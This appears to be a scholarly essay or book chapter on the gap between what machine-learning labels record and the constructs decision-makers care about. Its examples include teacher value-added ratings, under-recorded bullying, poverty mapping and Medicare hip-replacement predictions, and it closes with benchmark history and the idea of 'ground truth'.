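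*Test-retest reliability* is the extent to which a measure gives the same result at different times when the construct hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach use an example from Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, in which a value-added model gave Tim Clifford, a New York City middle-school teacher with more than 26 years' experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. They think it extremely unlikely that his teaching had changed that much. They don't identify the model as EVAAS, but they note that critics have found EVAAS unreliable too.

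A rough calculation shows how chance could produce a swing like this. Suppose teachers' true effects typically differ from the average by 3 points, and each pupil's score is typically off by 15 points for reasons unrelated to the teacher. With 25 pupils, the error in a teacher's result is typically 15 divided by the square root of 25, which is also 3 points. Half the variation between teachers' ratings is then noise, and ratings in successive years correlate at only 0.5 even if no teacher changes. If the ratings are percentile ranks of normally distributed results, about one in 600 teachers with a 6 would get 96 or more the next year, so a large city would occasionally have a case like Clifford's. His case is a reason to compare all the teachers' ratings across two years, which would show whether it was a rare exception or an extreme example of a general problem.

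### The seven aspects

*Face validity* means the measurements look plausible. Jacobs and Wallach call it a "sniff test" and admit it is subjective. EVAAS passes in part, since pupils learn from teachers and tests record some of what they learn, but Jacobs and Wallach find swings as large as Clifford's implausible.

*Content validity* is the extent to which an operationalization captures the whole construct, which depends on what people mean by the construct. Jacobs and Wallach treat teacher effectiveness as fairly uncontested, but parents seem to disagree about it. Some want high marks, while others would rather have a teacher who keeps a miserable child coming to school. Even if everyone agreed, the operationalization would have to use the right inputs and combine them properly. EVAAS uses only test scores, and it adds teachers' effects together. Suppose a fourth-grade teacher gets good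 results because the third-grade teacher taught fractions well. The sum has no separate term for how one year's teaching helps the next, so the fourth-grade teacher may get the credit.

Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, lost her job after a low value-added score, despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and parents. Jacobs and Wallach offer her case, also from O'Neil, as a failure of *convergent validity*, which is agreement with other measures of the same construct. They require those other measures to be well validated already, and it is not clear that reviews are. A principal may give a good review to a teacher because she is easy to manage. The disagreement shows that at least one measure was wrong about Wysocki, or that they measured different things, and the district needed to find out which before it fired her. Comparing her score with one from a second value-added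 model would not have helped much, because both would depend on the same sort of test.

*Discriminant validity* fails when measurements pick up some other construct. Jacobs and Wallach cite research by Amrein-Beardsley and Geiger, who found that EVAAS consistently gave lower scores to teachers in schools with more non-white pupils, poorer pupils, pupils in special education and pupils still learning English. The ratings may partly measure who is in the classroom. Another possibility, which Jacobs and Wallach consider much less likely, is that the more effective teachers avoid these schools. The correlation fits either explanation. Following teachers who change schools would give better evidence, because if a teacher's rating drops on arrival at a poorer school and recovers after leaving it, a change in teaching ability is probably not the cause.

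A measure has *predictive validity* if it predicts other things that should be related to the construct but were not used to build the measure, so this test differs from predicting held-out labels. An example for teachers is whether the pupils of highly rated teachers are more likely to finish school years later. Jacobs and Wallach give no such result for EVAAS. A positive result would be evidence for EVAAS if the pupils of high-rated and low-rated teachers were alike to begin with.

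*Hypothesis validity* is close to this, and Jacobs and Wallach concede that the two are not clearly distinct. Measurements have it if they support interesting hypotheses about the construct, for instance that teachers improve during their first few years. Jacobs and Wallach go too far when they say that ratings as variable as Clifford's are extremely unlikely to support most such hypotheses. Random error of 3 points in one teacher's rating shrinks to a tenth of a point in the average of 900 teachers, so a researcher could use noisy ratings to compare beginners with veterans, even though the same ratings would be a terrible basis for sacking any one teacher.

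*Consequential validity* concerns what happens when people use the measurements. Districts have used value-added scores to distribute resources and decide whether teachers keep their jobs, often without giving teachers any way to contest them. According to Jacobs and Wallach, some schools manipulated their scores, and teachers had a reason to "teach to the test". Once teachers drill pupils for the exam, a rise in scores is weaker evidence that the pupils understand more.

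### Objections to the approach

Some measurement specialists think consequences have no place in validity, since a thermometer is no less accurate when someone uses it to plan a cruel experiment. Messick replies that harm counts against a test's validity when it comes from a fault in the measurement, such as leaving out part of the construct. An example would be EVAAS marking teachers down because their pupils are poor. He treats harm that follows from an accurate description as a problem of social policy, which would be the case if EVAAS were perfectly accurate and publishing its ratings drove good teachers out of poor districts. Jacobs and Wallach credit Messick with introducing consequential validity, but he rejects the idea of a separate type under that name. They also go further than he does and say that people should not use measurements in a setting where the results would compromise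 values they want to uphold.

Messick's distinction is worth keeping because the two problems need different solutions, and a better test would not help with the second. But validity researchers cannot ignore consequences, although his critics conclude that they can. The lower ratings in poorer schools are a consequence and also one of the main reasons to suspect the measurement. Shepard (2016) adds that a simple definition does not guarantee good science.

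The philosophers Anna Alexandrova and Daniel Haybron raised a different objection in 2016, based on research into well-being. They accept the logic of construct validation but argue that researchers in practice rely on a narrow set of correlations and avoid theory. For example, researchers can show that a new happiness questionnaire correlates with an old one and that its items agree with one another, without saying what happiness is. *Validity in Psychological Tests* cites a 2017 review by Flake and colleagues, who found that authors often report reliability as their only evidence of construct validity. Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to state the network openly enough for others to reject it, and wrote that "Rationalization is not construct validation." Yet they also accepted vague and incomplete networks, which made it easier to avoid theory. A district could do the same with EVAAS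 by correlating the ratings with principals' reviews, without saying what it counts as good teaching.

The psychologist Joel Michell raises a more basic objection, that psychometricians assume attributes such as ability are quantities without testing whether they are. People might differ in ability only by order, so that one pupil knows more than another but there is no fact about how much more. EVAAS has to assume that ability is a quantity because it adds and subtracts points. Suppose one teacher's class goes from 20 to 40 and another's from 80 to 95. The first teacher has the larger gain, 20 points against 15. Squaring every score and dividing by 100 keeps all the scores in the same order, but the first class now goes from 4 to 16 and the second from 64 to about 90. The second teacher then has the larger gain, about 26 points against 12.

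Borsboom's dissertation offers a partial reply. It finds that hardly any psychological test would meet a strict theory of measurement that requires observable relations and experimental control over the attribute. Borsboom thinks the demand for control is unreasonable and would accept evidence that the attribute causes the scores. That may be enough to defend the claim that a test measures something, but it doesn't show that the scores have equal steps. A district doesn't need equal steps if it only wants to find the pupils with the lowest marks, but it does if it ranks teachers by their pupils' gains, because changing the scale can change which teacher ranks higher.

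## What accuracy on unseen data can and cannot show

Companies that sell models for rating teachers or pupils usually offer simpler evidence than a validation study, namely the model's accuracy on people whose records the developers left out of training. That test is worth running, because a model that fails it can't predict even its own label. But a good result shows only that the model predicts the label, and a district needs further assumptions to conclude that it measures the construct.

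### Two errors, one label

Let *f* be a model, *x* a pupil's features and *y* the pupil's label. A *loss function*, written ℓ, sets a penalty for the gap between the prediction *f(x)* and the label, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, define the *empirical error* as the average penalty over *n* held-out cases:

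*R̂(f) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]*

The *expected error* is the average penalty over the whole population from which those cases come:

*R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]*

Here *E* means the average over that population, and *X* and *Y* are the features and label of a person drawn from it at random. We can't compute the expected error because we don't have everyone's label, but we can estimate it with the empirical error. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify the estimate. The held-out cases must not have been used to build the model, must be independent draws from a single population, and must be numerous enough.

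A decision about extra help depends on a different quantity. If *Y∗* is the construct, in this case a pupil's need for help, the error that matters is

*R∗(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y∗)]*

*Y∗* doesn't appear in either of the first two formulas or in the three conditions. If a model gets 20% of the labels wrong in a test on 2,000 pupils, chance could easily have shifted that figure by a percentage point or two. In a test on 200,000 pupils, chance would rarely shift it by more than a fifth of a percentage point, so the district would know the expected error almost exactly.

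Suppose need is a yes-or-no matter, the model mispredicts the label for 20% of pupils, and the label is wrong about need for 10% of pupils. If the model mispredicted the label for all of that 10%, it was accidentally right about their need, and its error about need is only 10%. If it predicted all their labels correctly, its error about need is 30%. A larger test set, or a cleaner split such as one that keeps two records of the same pupil from ending up on both sides, gives a better estimate of how often the model mispredicts the label, but doesn't narrow the range between 10% and 30%.

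The loss function is an operationalization too, since it defines what counts as doing the task well. In ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, a program makes five guesses about a picture and succeeds if the correct label is among them. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a program can answer "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer and succeed. A program that answers with two other breeds of schnauzer and some objects that are in the street behind the dog fails.

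### Records that miss more cases in one group

Suppose a school district wants to find pupils who are being bullied. Groups A and B each have 1,000 pupils, 200 of whom are being bullied. The district has only the schools' incident records, which contain no false reports but are incomplete. Pupils in group A often tell a teacher, so the records include 60% of that group's cases. Pupils in group B trust teachers less, and the records include 30% of their cases.

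| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All pupils | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bullied | 200 | 200 |
| Bullied and on record | 120 | 60 |
| True rate | 20% | 20% |
| Recorded rate | 12% | 6% |

A model is *calibrated* if its scores match the observed rates, so that 12% of the people with a score of 12% turn out to have the label. A simple model could give every pupil in group A a score of 12% and every pupil in group B a score of 6%. It would be perfectly calibrated on held-out labels in both groups, but would score group A's risk as twice group B's even though the two groups are equally at risk. If the district divided its counsellors' time in proportion to the scores, group A would get two-thirds of it.

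A developer who compared this model with others on held-out records would have no reason to drop it. The next table shows the loss, which is the squared difference between score and outcome, averaged over both groups. Lower numbers are better.

| Scores | Error against the records | Error against true cases |
|---|---|---|
| 12% in group A, 6% in group B | 0.0810 | 0.1730 |
| 9% in both groups | 0.0819 | 0.1721 |
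| 20% in both groups | 0.0940 | 0.1600 |

When the developer tests the three models on records, the one that is right about bullying comes last and the one that is worst at predicting it comes first. More data would only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice. The first two rows also show that adding group membership as a feature, or something closely related to it such as neighbourhood, improves predictions of the records but worsens predictions of bullying.

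If the district knew that the records covered 60% and 30% of cases, it could divide 12% by 0.6 and 6% by 0.3 and get the true rate of 20% for both groups. But the records don't include those coverage rates. A recorded rate of 12% could come from a true rate of 20% with 60% coverage, a true rate of 40% with 30% coverage, or a true rate of 12% with nothing missing. The labels would look the same in each case, so the district can't work out from the labels alone which is true. The same arithmetic would apply to arrests and offences if police were more likely to catch offenders in one group than in another.

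### When the ranking survives

If there are no false records, a pupil's chance of being on record is the true risk multiplied by the coverage:

*P(Y = 1 | x) = P(Y∗ = 1 | x) × c(x)*

where *c(x)* is the chance that a true case with features *x* gets into the records. When *c* is the same for everyone, a model that predicts records perfectly also ranks people correctly by true risk. With coverage of 50%, three pupils whose true risks are 40%, 20% and 10% get scores of 20%, 10% and 5%. A counsellor with time for fifty pupils can safely start at the top of the list. A rule based on a fixed level, such as seeing every pupil with a risk above 25%, would wrongly leave out the first of the three. The ranking even survives some false records, as long as every pupil who isn't bullied has the same chance of a false record and true cases are more likely to be on record.

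With coverage of 60% in group A and 30% in group B, a pupil in group B needs more than twice the true risk of a pupil in group A to rank higher. For example, a pupil in group B with a true risk of 35% scores 10.5%, while a pupil in group A with a true risk of 20% scores 12%. The order within each group is still correct, so the model might be usable for choosing among pupils in one group.

Incomplete records can also make a good model look bad. A person might know exactly which pupils are being bullied but not which of them have told a teacher. If 20% of pupils are bullied and half of those cases are on record, the best score this person can get for predicting the records is about 0.44, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

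The Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict American teenagers' life outcomes at age 15, scored models on a similar scale. The organisers had survey data on more than 4,200 families and received 160 models. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that researchers can't conclude from these scores that life outcomes are unpredictable until they have ruled out other explanations, such as too few families or important features that nobody measured. Researchers would also need to rule out errors in the labels.

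### Predicting the label, or something else

A model that recovers held-out labels has predictive *accuracy*, but its predictive *validity* depends on how its outputs relate to things other than the label. Jacobs and Wallach use height as an example. Taller people generally weigh more, so measurements of height should help predict weight. They add that the predicted quantity can be a cause of the construct as well as an effect.

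In the bullying example, suppose a quarter of the bullied pupils in each group ask to change schools, so the district receives 50 requests from each group. If the model's scores reflected bullying, group A should produce about twice as many requests as group B, so the equal numbers are a sign that something is wrong. They don't prove it, because for all the district knows, bullied pupils in group B are more likely to ask. But the requests give the district information about bullying that it could not have got by testing the model on more incident records.

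The check works only if the second quantity doesn't depend on the same recording process as the label. Referrals to a counsellor would be a poor choice if they usually began with a pupil telling a teacher. Group A would then have twice as many referrals as group B, and the district would think this confirmed its scores.

### Mussgnug on predictive reframing

The philosopher Mussgnug argued in 2022 that machine learning developers routinely turn measurement problems into prediction problems, and called this "predictive reframing". The main example is poverty mapping. Governments and aid agencies need to know where poor people live now, but in some developing countries the last household survey is more than ten years old. Researchers have tried to fill the gap with models that use satellite images or mobile phone records, and they describe this as "predicting poverty". Such a model predicts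 the value that a particular survey measure would have given if someone had carried out the survey, not a future value.

In one study from Rwanda, researchers trained a model on phone records to predict a wealth index. The index came from eight phone survey questions about whether the household had a refrigerator, radio, television, bicycle, motor scooter and electricity, how large it was, and how many children it had. Mussgnug objects that the researchers explained how the index was built only in their supplementary material and never examined how well it measured poverty or whether it was good enough to guide policy. Another team noted briefly that "poverty" in their paper meant the Multidimensional Poverty Index and then used the two terms interchangeably.

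Guerdan and colleagues interviewed data scientists and found that many of their prediction tasks were really measurement problems, which supports Mussgnug. Fifteen interviews can't establish how common it is to treat measurement as prediction, but they show that the practice extends to education and healthcare.

An index can be a good measure of poverty, and a model can predict it well, without the predictions being a good measure of poverty. This is the more important of two objections to a division of labour that developers might defend, in which machine learning specialists predict the index and economists separately check whether it measures poverty well. Mussgnug's other objection is that developers seldom tell policymakers that the economists' check is missing, and have little incentive to.

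Correlations make the point precisely. Let *a* be the correlation between the model's predictions and the label, and *b* the correlation between the label and the construct. The correlation between the predictions and the construct can then be anything from

*ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))* to *ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))*

If the predictions have a correlation of 0.8 with the label (*a*) and the label has a correlation of 0.7 with the construct (*b*), the correlation between the predictions and the construct can be 0.56 plus or minus 0.43, or from about 0.13 to 0.99. The range is this wide because correlations behave like angles between arrows, where a smaller angle means a higher correlation and a right angle means none. The predictions are 37 degrees from the label, and the label is 46 degrees from the construct. If both angles run in the same direction, the predictions are 82 degrees from the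 construct, almost a right angle. If they run in opposite directions, the predictions are only 9 degrees from it. An accuracy test measures *a* and a validation study of the label measures *b*, but together they don't determine how well the predictions correlate with the construct.

The low end of the range could arise if phone records make it obvious who lives in a town, and households in towns are more likely to have electricity and a refrigerator. A model could then predict the wealth index quite well just by separating town from country. The index might be a decent measure of poverty because it also picks up differences between village households. The model misses those differences, so an aid agency that used it to choose among villages would learn very little.

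In the best case, the model is a better measure than the label it was trained on. Mussgnug suggests that a survey index might suit one region badly, and that a model based on satellite images and phone records might come closer to the truth there. Any test of the model's accuracy against the index would count that improvement as an error.

Mussgnug therefore proposes that developers treat such a model as a measuring instrument that they have calibrated against a reference. We say that a watch set by an atomic clock measures time, not that it predicts what the atomic clock would show. Developers would then have to defend their model as a measure of poverty, which they are well placed to do because they know the model best. The proposal assigns this responsibility sensibly, but it provides no new evidence. Finding out whether a disagreement with the index is a mistake or an improvement still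 requires information about poverty from outside the index.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Developers could often have ended up with a different model that passed the same tests. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) asks whether such models would give the same measurements. The paper calls a measurement *stable* if all the models that a training procedure could reasonably have produced give approximately the same value for the same case, in every setting where the quantity being measured keeps its meaning. Testing stability means comparing different models of the same quantity, whereas testing *robustness* means checking whether one model keeps performing well when its inputs or surroundings change.

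Žliobaitė demonstrates the problem with two simple models that estimated temperature from chemical sensor readings in an air-quality dataset. Each model used a different but overlapping set of sensors. Žliobaitė trained both on an early period and tested them on a later one. They had similar average errors, were about equally well calibrated, and got worse at a similar rate when Žliobaitė added noise to the inputs, so by the usual standards they were interchangeable. But the difference between their estimates changed in size and direction with the true temperature, so which model gave the higher estimate depended on how warm it was.

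The disagreements were only a few tenths of a degree, and Žliobaitė chose the sensors to make the point, so the experiment shows that the problem exists but not how serious it usually is. It could be much more serious for constructs such as need. A thermometer can show which temperature model is closer to the truth, but a school district has no comparable check on two equally accurate dropout models, one relying on attendance and the other on test scores. Whether a pupil counts as at risk might depend on which model the district happened to buy. Žliobaitė recommends training several models, comparing their outputs, and preferring the more stable ones even if they are slightly less accurate.

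Agreement between models is weak evidence of validity and is closer to evidence of reliability. In the bullying example, every model that used pupils' groups as an input and predicted the label accurately would put the average risk at 12% in group A and 6% in group B. The models would agree but all be wrong, because they would share a flawed label.

### The case for prediction alone

These concerns matter little for some decisions. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021), a textbook, opens with the astronomer Edmund Halley, who in 1693 used records of births and deaths from the city of Breslau to work out how many people of each age were alive there. The English king was raising money for a war by selling life annuities, which pay the buyer a fixed sum every year until death. The price was too low for young buyers and too high for old ones. Halley's table has 598 people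 aged 20 and 592 aged 21, a death rate of about 1%. It has 242 people aged 60 and 232 aged 61, a rate of about 4%. Halley could price an annuity from these figures without any theory of why people die. The seller stops paying when the buyer dies, and the parishes recorded deaths, so the label did not stand in for a construct.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, argue that many policy decisions are like this and that economists have neglected them. They contrast two people who are thinking about rain. One has to decide whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought, and needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. The other has to decide whether to take an umbrella to work, and needs only a forecast. If *π* is the payoff, *X₀* the action and *Y* the outcome, the value of doing a little more of the action is

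*dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)*

The first term is the direct benefit of the action, which depends on *Y*, since an umbrella is useful only if it rains. The second is the benefit from changing *Y*. It is zero for umbrellas, which don't affect the weather, so a good forecast is enough to decide whether to take one.

Their main example is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people. The operation costs about $15,000 and recovery takes months, so it does little good for a patient who dies soon after. Of 98,090 patients who had the operation in 2010, 4.2% died between one and twelve months later. Kleinberg and colleagues fitted a model to two-thirds of these patients, using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, and tested it on the rest. Among the 1% with the highest predicted risk, about half died in that period (the paper gives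 both 56% and 43.5%). They estimate that giving the operations of the riskiest tenth to other eligible patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million.

This is a strong case for prediction, because death is what makes the operation futile and deaths are well recorded. Kleinberg and colleagues still had to choose a cut-off. They counted an operation as futile if the patient died within a year, based on studies of recovery, but a patient who dies after eleven months may have had some months with less pain. The proposal would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year. Whether that is a fair exchange depends on how much each group would have gained from surgery, which death records don't show. Kleinberg and colleagues did find that high-risk patients had seen doctors for joint problems roughly as often as other patients, which is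 some evidence that these patients would not have benefited more than others.

Later defenders make a more limited claim. In *Machine Learning in Public Health and the Prediction-Intervention Gap*, Grote and Buchholz argue that policymakers shouldn't give up purely predictive models while they wait for causal methods, which often depend on assumptions that nobody can check in messy social settings. They cite a model that warns of circulatory failure in intensive care, where the equipment changes little and doctors know how to respond to its alarms. Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from online searches, had no such stability. It badly overestimated flu in 2013, when news coverage led more people to search for the word.

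Grote and Buchholz conclude that prediction is enough when the consequences of errors are known, data are plentiful, conditions are stable, and the target is narrow enough to keep measurement error small. The last condition concerns the label, and a developer can't show that it holds by reporting the model's accuracy. Their defence of prediction therefore relies on the kind of evidence that construct validation provides.

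Another argument is that the alternative is usually a person, who may be worse. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) holds that statistical prediction does at least as well as clinicians' judgement and often better. It adds that people can compare the two only on problems set up so that a machine can take part, which in practice means problems with a recorded outcome. If a counsellor was trying to find unhappy pupils and the recorded outcome is graduation, the comparison will count some of the counsellor's good decisions as mistakes.

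Some statisticians go further and regard all inference as prediction. In *Prediction isn't everything, but everything is prediction*, a post on a statistics blog, Leo recommends predicting observable events over estimating unobservable parameters that exist only inside a model. The statistician Andrew Gelman replied that latent quantities can be thought of as missing data, which would make measurement a kind of prediction too. This use of "prediction" is fine, but people can check a prediction of missing data only if the data eventually turn up. They can check a prediction that a pupil will graduate against the pupil's record four years later, but they will never have a record of the pupil's need.

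### Which decisions the defence covers

In the formula for umbrellas and rain dances, the model predicts *Y*, and *Y* also determines the payoff. The defence of pure prediction holds when the predicted outcome is the same as the one that determines the payoff, as with deaths and annuities. When the model predicts *Y*, such as graduation, but the payoff depends on *Y∗*, such as need, a better forecast of *Y* may not lead to better decisions.

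The formula also shows that having the right label isn't always enough. Suppose a district cares only about raising its graduation rate, so graduation is the right label. Tutoring would raise one pupil's chance of graduating from 30% to 35%, and another's from 60% to 80%. Even if a model predicted their chances without tutoring perfectly, ranking pupils by risk would put the first ahead of the second, though tutoring the second would raise the graduation rate four times as much. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, distinguish between choosing people by their risk and choosing them by the effect of helping them. They accept that an institution may have good reasons to put the people at highest risk first, but think it should make that choice openly. They also cite the evaluation of Wisconsin's dropout predictions, which suggested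 that the system had little or no effect on pupils' success.

Past decisions affect the labels as well. If a district has already been tutoring its weakest pupils, their graduation records show how such pupils do with tutoring, and a model trained on those records may give these pupils low risk scores. A district that relied on the scores might then stop tutoring them. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) examines whether data analyses written by language models account for the difference between risk under past decisions and risk under a new one.

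A model can become more accurate because its use harms patients. If doctors withhold a treatment from patients with a poor forecast, and the lack of treatment makes those patients do badly, the forecast comes true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyses this problem mathematically in a deliberately simple setting and concludes that hospitals should judge such models mainly by changes in treatment and in patients' health.

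Kleinberg and colleagues list other decisions that call for prediction, and some fit their argument better than others. A lender loses money when a borrower fails to repay, so records of repayment are close to what the lender cares about. The list also includes predicting which teachers will have the greatest "value added". That works if a school wants only higher test scores, but a school that wants good teachers would first have to show that gains in test scores measure good teaching.

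## Why computer scientists seldom draw the distinction

Jacobs and Wallach complain that computer scientists tend to treat a construct and its operationalization as the same thing. Possible explanations include the way the field measures progress, its vocabulary, its division of labour, a shortage of suitable data and ignorance of older debates. Most of these are easier to propose than to test. Their complaint also needs checking, because people who build models may think about the distinction without writing about it.

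### What published papers leave out

In 2020 Blodgett and colleagues read 146 papers on "bias" in language-processing systems, found that researchers used the word inconsistently, and urged them to say what they meant by it. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) found little sign that researchers had done so. Of the 189 papers on AI bias it reviewed, drawn from four leading conferences and organisations, 155 (82%) contained no working definition of bias. Their authors typically said that biases can do harm and then gave a technical definition. More than half of the 155 papers appeared in the last five years of the decade reviewed. A formula such as the gap between two groups' error rates is an operationalization, and readers can't judge it without knowing what kind of unfairness the authors had in mind.

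Authors also report selectively on labels. Many labels come from people who read a text and decide, for example, whether it is hateful. Geiger and colleagues (2020) studied papers that used machine learning to classify tweets. They found that researchers often label the data themselves or don't say where the labels came from, according to Malik's *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning* (2020). *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) checked a much larger sample, covering 2,667 labelling tasks in 1,603 papers on language processing from 2018 to 2025.

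| Detail of the labelling | Share of tasks for which authors report it |
|---|---|
| How they recruited the labellers | 90.4% |
| Labellers' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items labelled | 86.0% |
| The written guidelines, released to readers | 34.1% |
| Labellers' command of the language | 24.0% |
| Labellers' training | 18.7% |

The guidelines are the most serious omission, because they contain the working definition of the construct. Without them, a reader knows that three experts labelled 5,000 posts for hate speech but not what they counted as hate speech. The survey used a language model to read the papers. On a test set of 41 papers, its answers matched the researchers' final answers about as often as two human readers' answers matched each other (80% against 79%). The sample came from a search for phrases such as "human evaluation", so reporting may be worse in papers where labels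 get less attention.

Researchers who build tests for language models draw the distinction more often. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 such tests and found that 78.2% came with a definition of the ability they were supposed to measure, and that 53.4% of the papers offered some evidence of construct validity. The reviewers accepted quite modest evidence, such as tasks taken from real programming work, and judged nearly half of the definitions to be contested. Still, a majority of the researchers wrote about the gap between a score and an ability, and they had good reason to, since their product was a measurement. None of these surveys looked specifically at models of risk or need, where authors can present the work as prediction and never mention measurement.

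### What data scientists do about their labels

Guerdan and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists for an hour each in late 2023, eight who worked in education and seven who worked in healthcare. The data scientists first described a past project and how they had known whether the team had chosen the right label. They then chose a label from a list of recorded outcomes for an imaginary model that would find students who were "academically at-risk" or patients with high future "medical acuity". Finally, the interviewers showed them how well a model could predict each outcome and asked them to reconsider their choice.

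Many of their answers raised standard measurement concerns. One data scientist objected to using length of hospital stay as a sign of illness, because a patient may spend twelve hours in an emergency department when it is crowded or short of staff. This is a concern about discriminant validity, though Guerdan and colleagues say that the interviewees generally lacked the formal terms. Another had measured students' "work ethic" as the gap between their actual grades and the grades predicted from their test scores. While teaching a first-year class, this data scientist noticed that students who scored low on this measure were more willing than others to copy homework. The scores also matched later retention and graduation records. Grades can fall short of predictions for other reasons, such as an evening job, but these comparisons were real attempts to check the measure against outside evidence.

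The interviews count against the strongest form of the complaint, and Guerdan and colleagues say their findings partly contradict Mussgnug's account of predictive reframing. But besides being valid, a label had to be predictable, simple enough to explain and maintain, portable to other schools or hospitals, and affordable. Several data scientists had fixed limits for predictive performance. One used an area under the curve of 0.7 to decide whether a project should go ahead, a threshold Wisconsin's dropout model would have met. The data scientists' standards for validity were much more flexible, and in several projects they relaxed them to get a more accurate or simpler model.

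One data scientist first tried to predict heart problems in people with diabetes, found this hard, and switched to kidney problems. The model used blood and urine markers closely related to the new outcome, so some of the improvement in prediction may have been circular. The data scientist accepted this because the aim was to demonstrate a new method, but would have worried more about a model for use in a clinic.

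Guerdan and colleagues recruited interviewees from their own professional networks, required them to have training or experience in education or healthcare, and asked them directly about the "right" label. These interviewees therefore probably thought about validity more than most developers do. Even so, they tended to favor accuracy when it conflicted with validity. We need to explain why they did, and why so little of this thinking is published.

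### Scores that settle arguments

In 1969 John R. Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs, published a letter that dismissed people working on speech recognition as "mad inventors" and "untrustworthy engineers". He also discouraged further funding. *State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025) describes how the field responded to this distrust by looking for evidence of progress that an outsider could check. Researchers in other parts of artificial intelligence had also promised too much. Freiesleben and Zezulka recall that in 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system.

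DARPA, the American military research agency, paid for much of this work and needed a way to measure its progress. In the late 1980s it adopted what people now call the *common task framework*. An organiser sets a prediction task and publishes labelled data, competitors train their models on it, and the organiser automatically scores every model on labels it has withheld. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) names Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA as the people who did most to establish the framework. Around the same time, according to Hardt and Recht, a graduate student named David Aha put a collection of datasets online, and researchers began reusing the same ones as *benchmarks*, or shared tests.

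This system let a funder compare rival methods without deciding whose theory was right. Researchers at first disliked being ranked, but they soon began testing their own models as often as they could. The linguist Mark Liberman compared the cycle of training and testing to an addictive gambling game. Campolo argues that benchmarks work best when everyone accepts one of them and puts deeper disputes aside. One such dispute is whether the labels measure the right thing. A researcher who keeps raising it can't take part in the competition, because everyone's score depends on the same labels.

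In a 2001 essay, the statistician Leo Breiman described a similar divide between "two cultures" of statistical modelling. In one, statisticians assume a model of how nature turns inputs into outcomes and estimate its parameters. In the other, which Breiman wanted more statisticians to join, people treat the process as unknown and look for any algorithm that predicts the outcomes well. *Statistical modeling* (2020) attributes much of the second culture's success to common task frameworks. Breiman's contrast has limited bearing on constructs, because the two cultures disagree about how to relate inputs to outcomes, and both can take the choice of outcome as given. For example, a statistician with an elaborate causal model of graduation can confuse graduation with need as easily as someone using a black-box algorithm.

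Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, says that machine learning "turns on one simple trick", which is to split the data, train models on one part and rank them on the other. In an essay of the same name for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt accepts most of the usual criticisms of benchmarks and asks why they worked anyway. One answer is that rankings carry over from one dataset to another. The order of popular models on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, largely matches their order on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data designed to match ImageNet in size but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets.

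This suggests a respectable reason for computer scientists to take little interest in what labels mean. Even labels that measure nothing well can often show which learning method is best. But a school district can't rely on such labels to find out which pupils need help. The evidence for stable rankings comes mainly from image recognition, and Hardt adds that it doesn't extend to today's tests of language models on many tasks at once.

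The history and the fixed accuracy limits in Guerdan's interviews give reasonable support to the view that held-out scores draw attention away from questions about constructs. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) found something similar when they interviewed 26 software practitioners about fairness for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*. Some at first confused fairness with accuracy, and fairness often gave way to model performance and deadlines. But benchmarks can't be the whole explanation, because Flake and colleagues found that many psychologists, who have no leaderboards, also neglected construct validity.

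### "Ground truth"

In the 1960s, analysts of aerial photographs used "ground truth" to mean measurements made on the ground. If a photograph seemed to show wheat, someone could visit the field and check. *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) traces how the term spread from there to other fields. In machine learning, it now covers almost any labels, including ones that nobody could check in this way.

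They give the example of a well-known dataset for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. The labels come from a field guide that also had a third class, mushrooms of unknown edibility. The dataset's creator put these in the poisonous class, which is sensible if people will use the labels to decide what to eat. But the dataset doesn't show which mushrooms were moved, and researchers have treated the two remaining classes as the truth ever since. If one of those mushrooms is in fact harmless, a model that correctly classifies it as edible will be scored as wrong.

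In another example, researchers trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain and got 74% accuracy. They then merged the types into five broader classes, trained a new model, and got 92%. The second task was easier, so the higher accuracy doesn't mean the first labels were wrong. If people planning a landing need to distinguish two types of terrain that the broader classes combine, the less accurate model may be more useful to them.

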